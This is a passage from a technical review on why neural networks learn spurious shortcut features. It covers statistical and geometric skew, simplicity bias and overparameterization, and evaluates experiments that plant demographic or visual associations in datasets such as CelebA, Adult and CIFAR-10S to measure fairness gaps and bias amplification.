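- The model receives the shortcut and the core features as separate inputs, so it does not have to disentangle them.

One such task used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A linear classifier, which predicts from the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, had to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. It received enough features of each digit to separate the two classes, plus one number that represented a background colour. The colour matched the class more often than not in training, but always indicated the wrong class in testing. Test accuracy fell as the association in training grew stronger.

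This is puzzling because the simplest task of this kind doesn't produce the failure. Suppose the core feature and the shortcut are each either +1 or −1. The core feature always equals the label, and the shortcut equals the label in a share λ of the training examples, which are called aligned. (Nagarajan and colleagues call this share p, but the earlier formulas use p for the share of positives.) The classifier computes a × core + b × shortcut. Every training example is then one of four points, whatever the value of λ. The max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example, has a = 1 and b = 0, so it ignores the shortcut.

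Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why training can still end with a positive b: statistical skew, which comes from how often each kind of example occurs, and geometric skew, which comes from how hard the examples are to fit.

### Statistical skew

An example's margin is the classifier's output multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The usual training losses fall quickly as the margin grows. In the exponential loss, for instance, an example with margin m contributes e^(−m).

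If both weights start at zero, every example has the same loss and an equally large effect on the first step of gradient descent. All examples push a up. Aligned examples also push b up, while conflicting examples push it down, so the first change in b is proportional to λ − (1 − λ) = 2λ − 1. With λ = 0.95, the first step gives the shortcut 90% as much weight as the core feature.

Later steps reduce this share very slowly, because examples with large margins have almost no loss left and hardly affect the weights. For the four-point task, the weights under the exponential loss have an exact solution. After training time t (the number of steps times their size),

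a + b = ln(1 + 2λt) and a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − λ)t).

With λ = 0.95, this gives:

| Training time t | Core weight a | Shortcut weight b | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.38 | 1.47 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

The shortcut's weight never goes down but levels off at ½ ln(λ/(1 − λ)). Its relative influence shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing with the logarithm of time. Training ten thousand times longer, from t = 100 to t = 1,000,000, reduces b/a from 0.37 to 0.11.

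This classifier gets all four points right, since a is always larger than b, but it can fail when the core signal is weaker than in training. A conflicting example whose core feature has strength c gets a margin of ca − b, so the classifier gets it wrong whenever c is below b/a. At t = 100, it would misclassify a partly hidden bird with a core signal of 0.3 if its background conflicted with its class.

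Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for any task that meets their constraints and any dataset without geometric skew. The contribution of the shortcut to the output, divided by that of the core features, lies between two quantities proportional to

ln[(1 + λ)/(1 + √(λ(1 − λ)))] / ln t and ln[λ/(1 − λ)] / ln t.

Both are zero when λ is one half and grow with λ. A stronger association therefore takes longer to fade, and the decline is only as fast as 1/ln t.

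They then tested whether real networks show the same effect. They made two copies of a set of images and added a shortcut that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. For a second dataset, they repeated the matching images until these outnumbered the conflicting ones 10 to 1. Repeating an image adds no new point to fit, so the max-margin classifier stays the same and the second dataset has only statistical skew. They tested a simple network on MNIST and a ResNet, a standard deep image network, on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of objects. In CIFAR10, the shortcut was a coloured line. In both tests, the network trained on the repeated images was more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. The datasets with and without repetition contained the same distinct images, so this is good evidence that frequency alone can make a network rely on a shortcut.

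### Geometric skew

Gradient descent on linearly separable data approaches the max-margin classifier if it runs long enough. Statistical skew then fades, but geometric skew remains because it affects the max-margin classifier itself.

The max-margin classifier is also the classifier with the smallest norm, or length of its weight vector, among all those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more images with core features requires a larger norm. They suspect, but did not prove, that this is because larger datasets contain more of the rare, difficult examples. Conflicting examples are few, so using core features to fit only those requires a small norm. A classifier can therefore keep its norm small by using the shortcut for the many aligned examples and core features for the few exceptions.

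Suppose the hardest aligned example has a core signal of 0.2, while the few conflicting examples all have a core signal of 1. The shortcut is again +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a = 5, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. A classifier that uses both features needs

0.2a + b ≥ 1 for the hardest aligned example, and a − b ≥ 1 for the conflicting ones.

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are a = 1.67 and b = 0.67, with a norm of 1.8 instead of 5. This classifier makes no mistakes in training, but it misclassifies any new conflicting example with a core signal below 0.4. Adding one conflicting training example with a signal of 0.2 would bring b back to zero. The classifier uses the attribute here because the training set lacks hard conflicting examples, and the number of conflicting examples matters only because a small group is less likely to include a hard one.

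The corresponding theorem compares the norm needed to fit the conflicting examples with core features, ‖w_min‖, to the norm needed to fit all examples that way, ‖w_all‖. Stated informally, for a shortcut with values of +1 and −1, it is

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ b ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1.

In the example, the two norms are 1 and 5, so the limits are 0.11 and 4, and the true value is 0.67. The limits are loose, but they show the direction of the effect. As the conflicting examples disappear, the lower limit approaches 1, and reversing the shortcut is then enough to turn a margin of 1 negative. If the conflicting examples are as hard to fit as the whole dataset, the upper limit is zero.

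Nagarajan and colleagues also show that a linear classifier does not rely on the shortcut in these easy tasks if both skews are absent. The two skews are therefore probably the only mechanisms that make such models fail in these tasks. The researchers expect other mechanisms to appear with harder tasks and deep networks.

### Why simpler features come first

Neither skew requires the shortcut to be easier to learn than the core features. When the shortcut is easier, the network also learns it earlier, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

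Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analysed this for a two-layer convolutional network, a small version of the networks that classify images. Their artificial images consist of patches. One patch contains the core feature with strength β_c, another contains the shortcut with strength β_s, and the rest is noise. Let x be how closely one of the network's filters matches a feature. In each training step, x grows by an amount proportional to x², so even a small lead soon becomes a very large one. The growth rate is at least about β_s³(2λ − 1) for the shortcut and at most about β_c³ for the core feature. The shortcut therefore wins the early race if

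β_c³ < β_s³(2λ − 1).

The network then predicts the attribute instead of the label. It is right on the share λ of examples where the two agree and wrong on all the others, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it quickly, even from unbalanced data. If λ is one half, the shortcut's gradient is zero from the start.

By this condition, a shortcut at λ = 0.95 needs to be only 4% stronger than the core feature, compared with 71% at λ = 0.6. However, the proof assumes a much stronger shortcut and covers only early training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar condition, β_s(2λ − 1) > β_c, for very wide networks that behave almost like linear models. At λ = 0.95, the shortcut must then be 11% stronger than the core feature. The exact threshold depends on the model, but in both cases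 a weaker shortcut suffices when the association is stronger.

Once a network has learned the shortcut, it learns the core feature more slowly. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, show this with parity functions, which multiply several inputs that are each +1 or −1. Changing any one input reverses the sign of the product, so a network needs all of them to do better than chance. This makes parities of more inputs harder to learn. In a typical experiment, the shortcut was a parity of 4 inputs and the core feature was a parity of 10.

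Suppose one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible, and the rest still outputs almost nothing. The best prediction from the shortcut alone gives probability λ to the label it indicates. Under the usual logistic loss, each example affects the weights in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label:

- For aligned examples this probability is 1 − λ, and they make up a share λ of the data.
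- For conflicting examples it is λ, and they make up a share 1 − λ.

Each kind contributes λ(1 − λ). For the shortcut the two contributions cancel, so its weight stops changing. For the core feature they add up to 2λ(1 − λ). Without an association, the model would give the wrong label a probability of one half for every example, and the total would be ½. The gradient for the core feature is therefore smaller by a factor of

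2λ(1 − λ) / ½ = 4λ(1 − λ).

The factor is 0.64 at λ = 0.8, 0.19 at λ = 0.95 and 0.04 at λ = 0.99. With 95% aligned examples, the core feature therefore starts with about a fifth of its normal gradient. The factor holds only under the stated conditions, for parity features and gradients averaged over unlimited data. It applies when the network has learned the shortcut but has not yet begun to learn the core feature, and the slowdown eases later.

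In the experiments, raising λ hardly delayed learning of the core feature until λ passed a threshold, after which the delay grew sharply. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused some delay. With unlimited fresh data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 0.99, but with limited data the delay led to worse final performance. When λ was high, the network also retained the shortcut after learning the core feature. The two features mostly occupied separate neurons, which helps explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce reliance on a shortcut.

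The order is not always so clear. Qiu and colleagues tested "staircase" functions, in which learning simple parts helps with the harder ones, as often happens in real images. In those tests, the network learned both features at the same time.

### Whether the core features catch up

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, gave the first proof that follows a two-layer nonlinear network from its random initialization to its final errors under ordinary training. In their model, the label depends on whether two of the d inputs differ (the XOR function), so neither input alone helps predict the label. A third input, the shortcut, equals the label in the aligned examples.

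At first, the weights for both features grow at a similar exponential rate, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with the square root of d. Once the shortcut gives the aligned examples large margins, these examples have little effect on the weights, and the weights for the core feature almost stop growing. After training that would have been long enough to learn XOR had there been no shortcut, the network is right about nearly all aligned examples and wrong about nearly all conflicting ones.

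The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as d grows, so it does not cover a dataset in which, say, a fixed 5% of examples conflict. For fixed shares, LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with 100 inputs. When the share was large enough, some neurons began to learn the core feature after about 500 steps. The shortcut's weights grew and then shrank, but did not disappear. In a simplified model of one neuron, the core weight eventually overtakes the shortcut weight, growing at the rate

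R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln[λ/(1 − λ)].

If the core weight starts at 0.01, it takes about three times as long to overtake the shortcut weight when 1% of the examples conflict with the shortcut as when 5% do. How much a trained network relies on the shortcut can therefore depend on when training stopped.

Which features a network learns also depends on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) compares learning to compressing a dataset into a rule plus a list of corrections. A simple shortcut makes a short rule, but its list of corrections grows as examples are added. The core features make a longer rule that needs fewer corrections, so the rule and corrections together are shorter only when the dataset is large.

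Suppose an attribute matches one of two equally common labels 95% of the time. Correcting its predictions takes about 0.29 bits per example, which is H(Y|A) in bits instead of nats. If the perfect core rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut, the core rule compresses the data better after about 3,500 examples. With a 99% match, this takes about 12,400. The same reasoning implies that less data can sometimes help by keeping a network from learning complex, unreliable cues. In a partly artificial benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the order that optimal compression predicts.

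*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) treats the training examples as players in a game whose payoffs depend on how well their gradients agree. It concludes that computing each step from all the data favours shortcuts, while the random variation in small batches, as used in ordinary training, favours core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that training in batches also favours shortcuts, but their batches were very large (5,000 examples in the simulations) and so had little random variation. The game analysis also addresses a different question from theirs, namely which features remain stable in the long run, and it assumes that separate parts of the network specialize in separate features.

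### Larger models

A model is overparameterized if it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. Larger models usually have a lower average error, but Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that they can do worse on conflicting examples. They tested hair colour in CelebA, where blond hair is associated with women, and bird type in Waterbirds, the set of bird photographs. Training gave extra weight to rare combinations of label and attribute. The table shows test errors in the worst group:

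| | Best small model | Models that fit all training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | More than 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The large models had their highest error rates on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds over land, although they had classified every training example from those groups correctly. Larger size removed most of the benefit of weighting. The figures do not show that size makes ordinary training worse, because models of every size did poorly on the worst group without the extra weights.

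Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorization. A large model can fit any single example through random details that have no effect on other examples, but doing so increases its norm. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorize only the conflicting examples, while one that relies on noisy core features has to memorize a fixed fraction of the whole dataset. When conflicting examples are rare and the core features are noisier than the shortcut, relying on the shortcut therefore gives a smaller norm. This resembles geometric skew, except that here the core features do not predict the label perfectly.

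Giving the conflicting examples more weight doesn't help, because the max-margin classifier depends on which points are in the dataset, not on their weights. For a simplified linear model, the team proved that the worst-group error can be below 25% without features to memorize with, and at least 67% with enough of them. The proof covers only extreme cases, where about one example in 2,000 is conflicting.

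Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples, 90% of them aligned, support the explanation. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, or made aligned and conflicting examples equally common, larger models did better on the worst group.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) measures how much a model relies on a shortcut after ordinary training. The test combines the shortcut from one example with the core features of another, such as a truck pasted onto the background of a boat photo. If the output still varies with the first example's label, the model must be using the shortcut. The paper proves that linear regression with enough data and no penalty on large weights does not rely on the shortcut on average, but that adding a penalty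 makes it do so.

Suppose, for example, that the target equals the core feature, the shortcut has a correlation of 0.9 with the core feature, and both features have variance 1. Without a weight penalty, the best weights are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the shortcut. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the best weights are 0.73 and 0.23. Splitting the weight between two correlated features increases the error, but reduces the penalty by more.

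Bombari and Mondelli also show that a simplified overparameterized network behaves as if it had such a penalty even when the penalty is zero. This may be why the real two-layer networks in their experiments kept using shortcuts without a penalty. They also prove that, with enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where a larger penalty still increases reliance on the shortcut. A developer who tunes a model on test data with the same association as the training data will therefore tend to choose one that uses the shortcut.

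### Disparities without an association

A network can perform differently across groups even if the label and the attribute are independent. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet to tell cats from dogs in photographs, most of them bluish and some greenish, with no correlation between tint and animal. When all the test photographs were greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20%.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of such disparities that compares two ways of training. In one, each group has its own model, and the difference between the groups' test errors shows how much harder one group is to predict. In the other, both groups share a model. Bias amplification occurs if the difference in errors is larger with the shared model. Other studies instead measure amplification by comparing a model's predictions with the association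 in its training data.

The theory covers linear regression with a penalty on large weights, in a version that imitates networks of different sizes. Its formulas for each group's error closely match simulations. Amplification can occur even when the groups are equal in size and there is no spurious correlation. In those simulations, however, the groups differed in the variance of their features and in the true rule linking features to labels, so one model had to fit two rules.

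Amplification was usually stronger in overparameterized models and grew as the penalty got smaller. Stopping training after time t acts roughly like a penalty of 1/t, which suggests that these models amplify disparities more the longer they train. Smaller models usually reduced disparities. A shared model can also help the group with worse data. The team coloured MNIST digits red or green at random and gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Separate networks for each colour had quite different error rates, but a shared network had similar error rates for both, apparently because the cleaner red examples helped it learn the green digits.

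Subramonian and colleagues measure differences in error, so their theory is about Type I bias. It shows that errors can still differ between groups when the groups are the same size and there is no association, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on the attribute.

### When a protected attribute fits the theory

Most of these proofs concern linear models or two-layer networks, and researchers built the shortcuts into the data. The mathematics is not specific to sex, race or age. Experiments with deeper networks mostly agree with the predicted directions, but they don't show that a formula such as 4λ(1 − λ) holds for a deep network trained on real images.

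In many of the models, the shortcut is a single clean input, like the column for sex in a table, but a network that classifies images must first learn to recognize the attribute. Jones and Glocker's networks recognized sex far more reliably in chest X-rays than in retinal photographs. Sex is therefore a more plausible shortcut in chest X-rays, especially for a disease with subtle signs. In retinal photographs, a network would probably learn an obvious sign of disease first. These results are only a rough guide, because they show how well a fully trained network recognizes sex, while the theory of simplicity bias concerns how early a network learns to recognize it.

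Several of the proofs also assume that the core features look the same in both groups among examples with the same label. If a disease looks different in men and women, a network may need the patient's sex to interpret the signs correctly. The network's predictions can then depend on sex even though it does not use sex as a shortcut.

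## Experiments that plant an association in the training data

If the theory is right, a network should use an attribute more as its association with the label gets stronger, even when the core features are enough to predict the label. Comparing existing datasets is a poor test of this because they also differ in size, difficulty and label quality. Several research teams have therefore set the strength of the association themselves and measured how the model changed.

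### The shared design

The researchers choose how many training examples have each combination of label and attribute. They train an ordinary network on these examples, then test it on data where every combination is equally common. They repeat the experiment with a different share of conflicting examples, ideally keeping the groups the same size so that a shortage of one group can't explain the result. On a balanced test set, a parity gap can come only from the model's errors. If the gap grows as the association gets stronger and nothing else changes, the association is very likely the cause.

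Papers often give accuracies for this kind of test instead of parity gaps, but it is easy to convert them. With two labels and two groups, a balanced test set gives

parity gap = accuracy on aligned examples − accuracy on conflicting examples,

where "aligned" means that a test example follows the association from training. To see why, take the group that training linked to the positive label. Its positive predictions are the aligned examples that the model gets right and the conflicting ones it gets wrong. In the other group, they are the conflicting examples it gets right and the aligned ones it gets wrong. Subtracting one group's share from the other's leaves the difference in accuracy. A perfect model therefore has no gap, while a model that simply outputs the attribute is right about all aligned examples and no conflicting ones, a gap of 100 points.

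### Are the two biases unrelated?

Li and colleagues began with artificial data. Each example has a core feature u and an attribute of +1 or −1. The core feature lies close to +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its sign always gives the label. In training, 99% of group +1 is negative and 99% of group −1 is positive. The researchers trained a single-layer classifier on these two inputs and tested it on balanced data, averaging ten runs. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two:

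| | Group +1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Labelled positive | 35.9% | 64.6% |
| True positive rate | about 72% | about 100% |
| False positive rate | about 0% | about 29% |

The classifier used the attribute, although it didn't need to. It missed 28% of the positives in group +1, so it must have required u to be above about 0.88. The attribute's weight was therefore about 88% of the core feature's. In the four-point task from the previous section, training on 99% aligned examples gives nearly the same ratio at a training time of 10. By a training time of 100, the ratio would be 0.66 and the classifier would miss only about 4% of these positives. So the size of the bias in this experiment probably depends on when training stopped.

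Li and colleagues present the result as Type II bias without Type I bias because accuracy is the same in both groups. But the true positive rates differ by 28 points, so the result is free of Type I bias only if performance is measured by accuracy.

Their opposite case, Type I bias without Type II, also needs a qualification. Here the minority group made up 1% of the training data, and its core feature was shifted down by one unit. The classifier ignored the attribute and applied the majority's cutoff to everyone. It labelled a third of each group positive, but its accuracy was 100% on the majority and only 65% on the minority. These figures imply that about a third of the majority and two thirds of the minority were truly positive. The classifier missed half of the minority's positives, which happened to offset the minority's higher rate of positives. If half of each group had been positive,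 the same classifier would have labelled 50% of the majority and 25% of the minority positive. So neither experiment shows that the two biases are unrelated.

### Planted associations with real people

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues used the Adult census records. They built two training sets of 3,538 records each. In one, all the women had the higher income and all the men had the lower income, and the other reversed this. They then added conflicting records in steps, trained a three-layer network on each version and tested it on 7,076 records divided equally among the four combinations of sex and income.

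In both series, the gap in predicted income between the sexes grew as H(Y|A) fell. Reversing the association also reversed the gap, which would not have happened if the network had simply found it easier to recognize high earners among men.

Each quarter of the test set contains 1,769 people, the number of women with the higher income in the entire dataset. The first training set also contains 1,769 such women. Unless the researchers repeated some records, the same women must have been in both sets. A network can memorize the right answers for people it has seen, and if those people are mostly aligned examples, this inflates the parity gap. Memorization could plausibly explain a small gap, but not a nearly complete one.

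The gap was nearly complete when the training data contained no conflicting records, an extreme case that Li and colleagues had tested in 2023. The network classified 50.6% of the balanced test set correctly but only 1.2% of its conflicting half, so it must have been right on nearly all of the aligned half. A program that used only each person's sex would score almost the same.

They did the same with CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair. The extreme training set contained 89,754 photographs, all of blond women or of men who were not blond. A ResNet-18 trained on them was right about 66.1% of 720 balanced test images but only 33.9% of the 360 conflicting ones. Guessing at random would have been right half the time. The table compares the three experiments at their strongest associations:

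| | Conflicting examples in training | Accuracy, aligned | Accuracy, conflicting | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1% | 100% | 72% | 29 points |
| CelebA, blond hair | None | 98% | 34% | 64 points |
| Adult, income | None | 100% | 1% | 99 points |

Without conflicting examples, the label and the attribute always coincide in the training data, so a network can fit the data by learning either hair colour or sex. Its errors are therefore not failures to learn from the data. The experiment shows which of the two the network tends to learn. For CelebA it was mostly sex, but hair colour had some influence, since a network that recognized only sex would have been wrong about almost all conflicting images. Hair colour is easy to see, whereas census records give only weak clues to income, which probably explains why sex replaced the intended label almost completely in Adult but not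 in CelebA.

Li and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between men and women in the extreme CelebA case, and suggest that the network may have been making arbitrary predictions for both. The low accuracy on conflicting images points to a simpler explanation, that the network mostly predicted that women were blond and men were not. Such a network is wrong about women who aren't blond and men who are, so its accuracy is similar for both sexes even though its predictions are very different.

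The 2023 team tested 16 intermediate sets between the extreme set and the original CelebA training set of 162,770 images. Accuracy on both test sets rose as they added conflicting images. But they kept the number of aligned images fixed, so the sets with weaker associations were also larger. Nearly all of the added images showed women who weren't blond. By the published percentages, women made up about a quarter of the extreme set but 58% of the original. The CelebA series therefore can't separate the effect of the association from the effects of dataset size and group size. Their 2023 Adult experiments avoided this by keeping the total at 7,076 records throughout, and accuracy rose in the same way.

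### Colour as a stand-in for a protected attribute

A researcher can show a network the same photograph in colour and in grayscale, but can't show it the same person as a man and as a woman while changing nothing else. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, used this to build CIFAR-10S from the CIFAR-10 photographs of ten kinds of objects. In each of five classes, 95% of the 5,000 training images were in colour and 5% in grayscale. In the other five, the proportions were reversed. Half of all training images were therefore in colour. The test set contained every test photograph in both versions.

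They compared three ResNet-18 networks on the colour test images:

| Training images | Accuracy on colour images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All in colour | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| All in grayscale | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| Mixed, with the 95–5 association | 89.0% | 11.0% |

The network trained on mixed images did worse on colour photographs than one trained only on grayscale images. Its mistakes suggest that the association between colour and class was the cause. When every test image was in colour, it predicted mostly the five classes that had been in colour during training. A lack of information can't be the reason, since colour images contain everything that their grayscale versions do.

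The matched copies also give a direct measure of Type II bias. If colour had no effect, each version of the test set would account for half of the predictions for each class. On average, one version accounted for 57% and the other for 43%. The bias is much smaller than in the extreme CelebA experiment, which makes sense because 5% of the training images in each class contradicted the association.

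Wang and colleagues checked that the result did not depend on colour alone by replacing the grayscale images with cropped or blurred ones, or with pictures of the same kinds of objects from another collection. Average accuracy ranged from 73.7% to 89.2%. Some of the low scores must be due to the images being harder to recognize. But a training method that accounted for the association improved accuracy by about 4 to 6 points in every version, so at least that much of the lost accuracy was avoidable.

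In another of their tests, they trained a simple classifier to tell colour images from grayscale using the internal features of a network trained only on colour images. The classifier was right 82% of the time, even though the network could not have learned any link between colour and class. Networks can therefore encode an attribute without having had any reason to use it, so finding sex or race in a network's features isn't evidence of a shortcut.

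### When predictions exaggerate the association

The experiments so far test whether a network carries an association into data where it is absent. A network can also exaggerate an association that is still present, which researchers call bias amplification. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) made the idea widely known in *Men Also Like Shopping*. Their models predicted from photographs both an activity and the gender of the person doing it. Men were 33% of the people in the training images of cooking, but only 16% in the model's predictions. Amplification averaged 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and 3.6 points in a second collection, COCO, in which the model recognized 66 kinds of objects.

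*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found serious problems with this measure. It counts an object as linked to men if men appear in more than half of its images, regardless of how common men are in the dataset. In COCO, men appear in 56% of the images with ovens but in 71% of images overall, so ovens are really linked to women. The model strengthened that link by predicting fewer men with ovens, but the measure counted this as a 10-point reduction in bias.

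The measure also mixes two kinds of error. For keyboards, the share of men rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. But the model predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of images of men, when it should have done so in 0.32%. The share rose because the model labelled too many people with keyboards as men, which is a bias in recognizing gender. Type II bias would require gender to affect the recognition of keyboards.

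The model's cutoff accounted for nearly all of the average amplification in COCO. The model labelled 75.6% of the images as showing men, but only 71.2% did. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cutoff to make the two rates match, amplification fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. The 2017 finding is therefore weak evidence that networks exaggerate associations between people and objects.

Wang and Russakovsky proposed separate scores for the two directions. The score that matters for Type II bias compares how often the model predicts a label in each group with how often the label is true there. For two groups and two labels, it simplifies to

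amplification = ½ × (parity gap of the predictions − parity gap of the true labels).

A score of zero means that predictions are as closely associated with the attribute as the labels are, so a model that predicts every label correctly scores zero, whatever its parity gap. The lender's most accurate rule from the earlier example scores 4 points, so amplification can occur even when a classifier is as accurate as the evidence allows. When the evidence about a person is unclear, the rule always picks the label that is more common in that person's group, so its predictions follow the group more closely than the labels do.

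With the new score, amplification from gender to objects in COCO was 0.09 points, with a margin of error of 0.17, so there was no clear sign of amplification. The score fell to −0.51 when the researchers completely covered the people in the images, so seeing people seems to have had a small effect on which objects the model recognized.

### What makes amplification stronger

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, planted an attribute in image collections and varied one condition at a time. They randomly divided the classes into a positive and a negative half. The attribute was whether an image was inverted, as in a photographic negative. They inverted a share ½ − ε of the positive images and ½ + ε of the negative ones, so that ε = 0 gives no association and ε = ½ a perfect one. At ε = 0.3, 20% of the positives and 80% of the negatives were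 inverted. They repeated most experiments with 20 random divisions of the classes. They gave the test sets the same association as the training sets so that they could measure how much the models exaggerated it.

**Strength of the association.** There was no amplification at ε = 0. It generally grew with ε, then fell close to ε = ½, where the association was complete, so no model could exaggerate it. At that point, predictions from networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, were less biased than the labels. This is probably because a model can't follow an attribute perfectly if it sometimes fails to recognize it, and a separate network could recognize inverted CIFAR-100 images only 96% of the time.

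**Size of the model.** Starting with a 110-layer network, Hall and colleagues varied the depth (down to 8 layers), the width, and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In each case, amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity. They suggest that a very limited model can learn only the easiest feature, here inversion, while a very large one can learn the objects and also use inversion to become more confident. The higher amplification in large models is consistent with the theory that spare capacity favours shortcuts.

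The result for weight decay is harder to reconcile with theory. Accuracy was highest at a weight decay of 0.00019 and amplification was lowest at 0.00052, so increasing the penalty past the most accurate setting initially reduced amplification. Bombari and Mondelli's proof for linear regression predicts that a larger penalty in that range would increase reliance on the shortcut. Amplification and reliance are different measures, and a deep network is not a linear regression, but the disagreement is a reason to test the proof's prediction on deep networks before applying it to them.

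**Amount of data.** Networks trained on different fractions of the CIFAR-100 training images, from a tenth to all of them, amplified the association most at intermediate fractions. Hall and colleagues think that a network trained on few images memorizes accidental details and doesn't learn the association well enough to exaggerate it. Collecting less data isn't a good way to reduce amplification, because accuracy was also lowest with little data.

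**Ease of recognizing the attribute.** At ε = 0.3, amplification was strongest early in training. The network soon became accurate on aligned images, but its accuracy on conflicting images started very low and rose slowly. The team then swapped the roles, so the network had to recognize inversion and the object became the attribute. This time, the early predictions were less biased than the labels. Both experiments used the same images, so the reversal is strong evidence that a network uses an attribute early because it is easy to recognize.

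For a finer test, they blended two photographs, one of the object to classify and one of an object that served as the attribute. When the attribute was faint, the predictions were less biased than the labels. Amplification began to rise once the attribute was more visible than the label, and it kept rising as the label faded. These results support the theory of simplicity bias in a 110-layer network, much deeper than the two-layer models in the proofs. However, the experiments covered only images with two labels and two groups.

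### Separating the two proposed causes

Li and colleagues attribute Type I bias to having too few examples of a group and Type II bias to an association between label and attribute. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed group size and labels separately in five tabular datasets and two medical image collections. To create underrepresentation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, keeping the share of positives among any remaining members roughly the same. To create label bias, they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, which links the group to the negative label. They did not change the test data.

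They excluded the protected attribute from the inputs, so a model could use it only through proxies, other features that reveal it. To measure their strength, the team trained a second model to predict the attribute from the remaining inputs and recorded its AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. The table shows how far the true positive rate in the disadvantaged group fell below that in the advantaged group, in percentage points. The results are for logistic regression on the tabular data and deep networks on the images:

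| Dataset and attribute | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives changed | All positives changed | Proxy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (local crime rates), race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
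| German (credit), age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing the entire disadvantaged group increased the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight cases, whereas changing all of the group's positive labels did so in six. The results were similar for the other models and for the demographic parity gap.

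False labels did more damage where the proxies were stronger. Changing all positive labels widened the gap by 27 to 47 points where the proxy AUROC was at least 0.93, by 18 or 19 points for German and Fitzpatrick17k, and by no more than 4 points where the AUROC was below 0.7. In Folktables, where a model can hardly tell the groups apart, the true positive rate fell for both groups.

A shorter account by the same team, *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues), gives more detail on Adult. Starting with 13 features, they repeatedly removed the one most correlated with sex. As the proxy AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.79 with ten features and 0.57 with six, false labels had less and less effect on the gap. Some of the removed features may also have helped predict income, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of proxies. But the result agrees with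 Jones and Glocker's finding that mislabelling does more harm when a network can easily recognize the group.

These results don't fit well with the idea that each type of bias has a separate cause. Changing the labels increased both the parity gap and the difference in true positive rates, which Li and colleagues count as Type I bias. Group size, their proposed cause of Type I bias, had little effect until almost no one from the group was left. In their own experiment on Adult, accuracy for the smaller group also fell most clearly when very few examples remained.

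The study has two weaknesses as evidence about associations. First, the changed labels were false, so a model that learned them perfectly would have been wrong about those people even if it had no tendency to take shortcuts. The Adult and CelebA experiments changed only the selection of examples and kept the original labels, so they are cleaner tests of whether an association is enough. Second, some estimates are imprecise. In Crime, the gap after the group's removal had a standard deviation of 13 points across ten repetitions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

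Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that it may be better to leave a group out of training than to include it with slightly wrong labels. When 20% of the positive labels were changed, leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight cases, but only the 13-point reduction for marital status was more than twice its standard deviation. The suggestion is plausible, particularly where proxies are strong, but the evidence for it is weak.

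### Newer types of model

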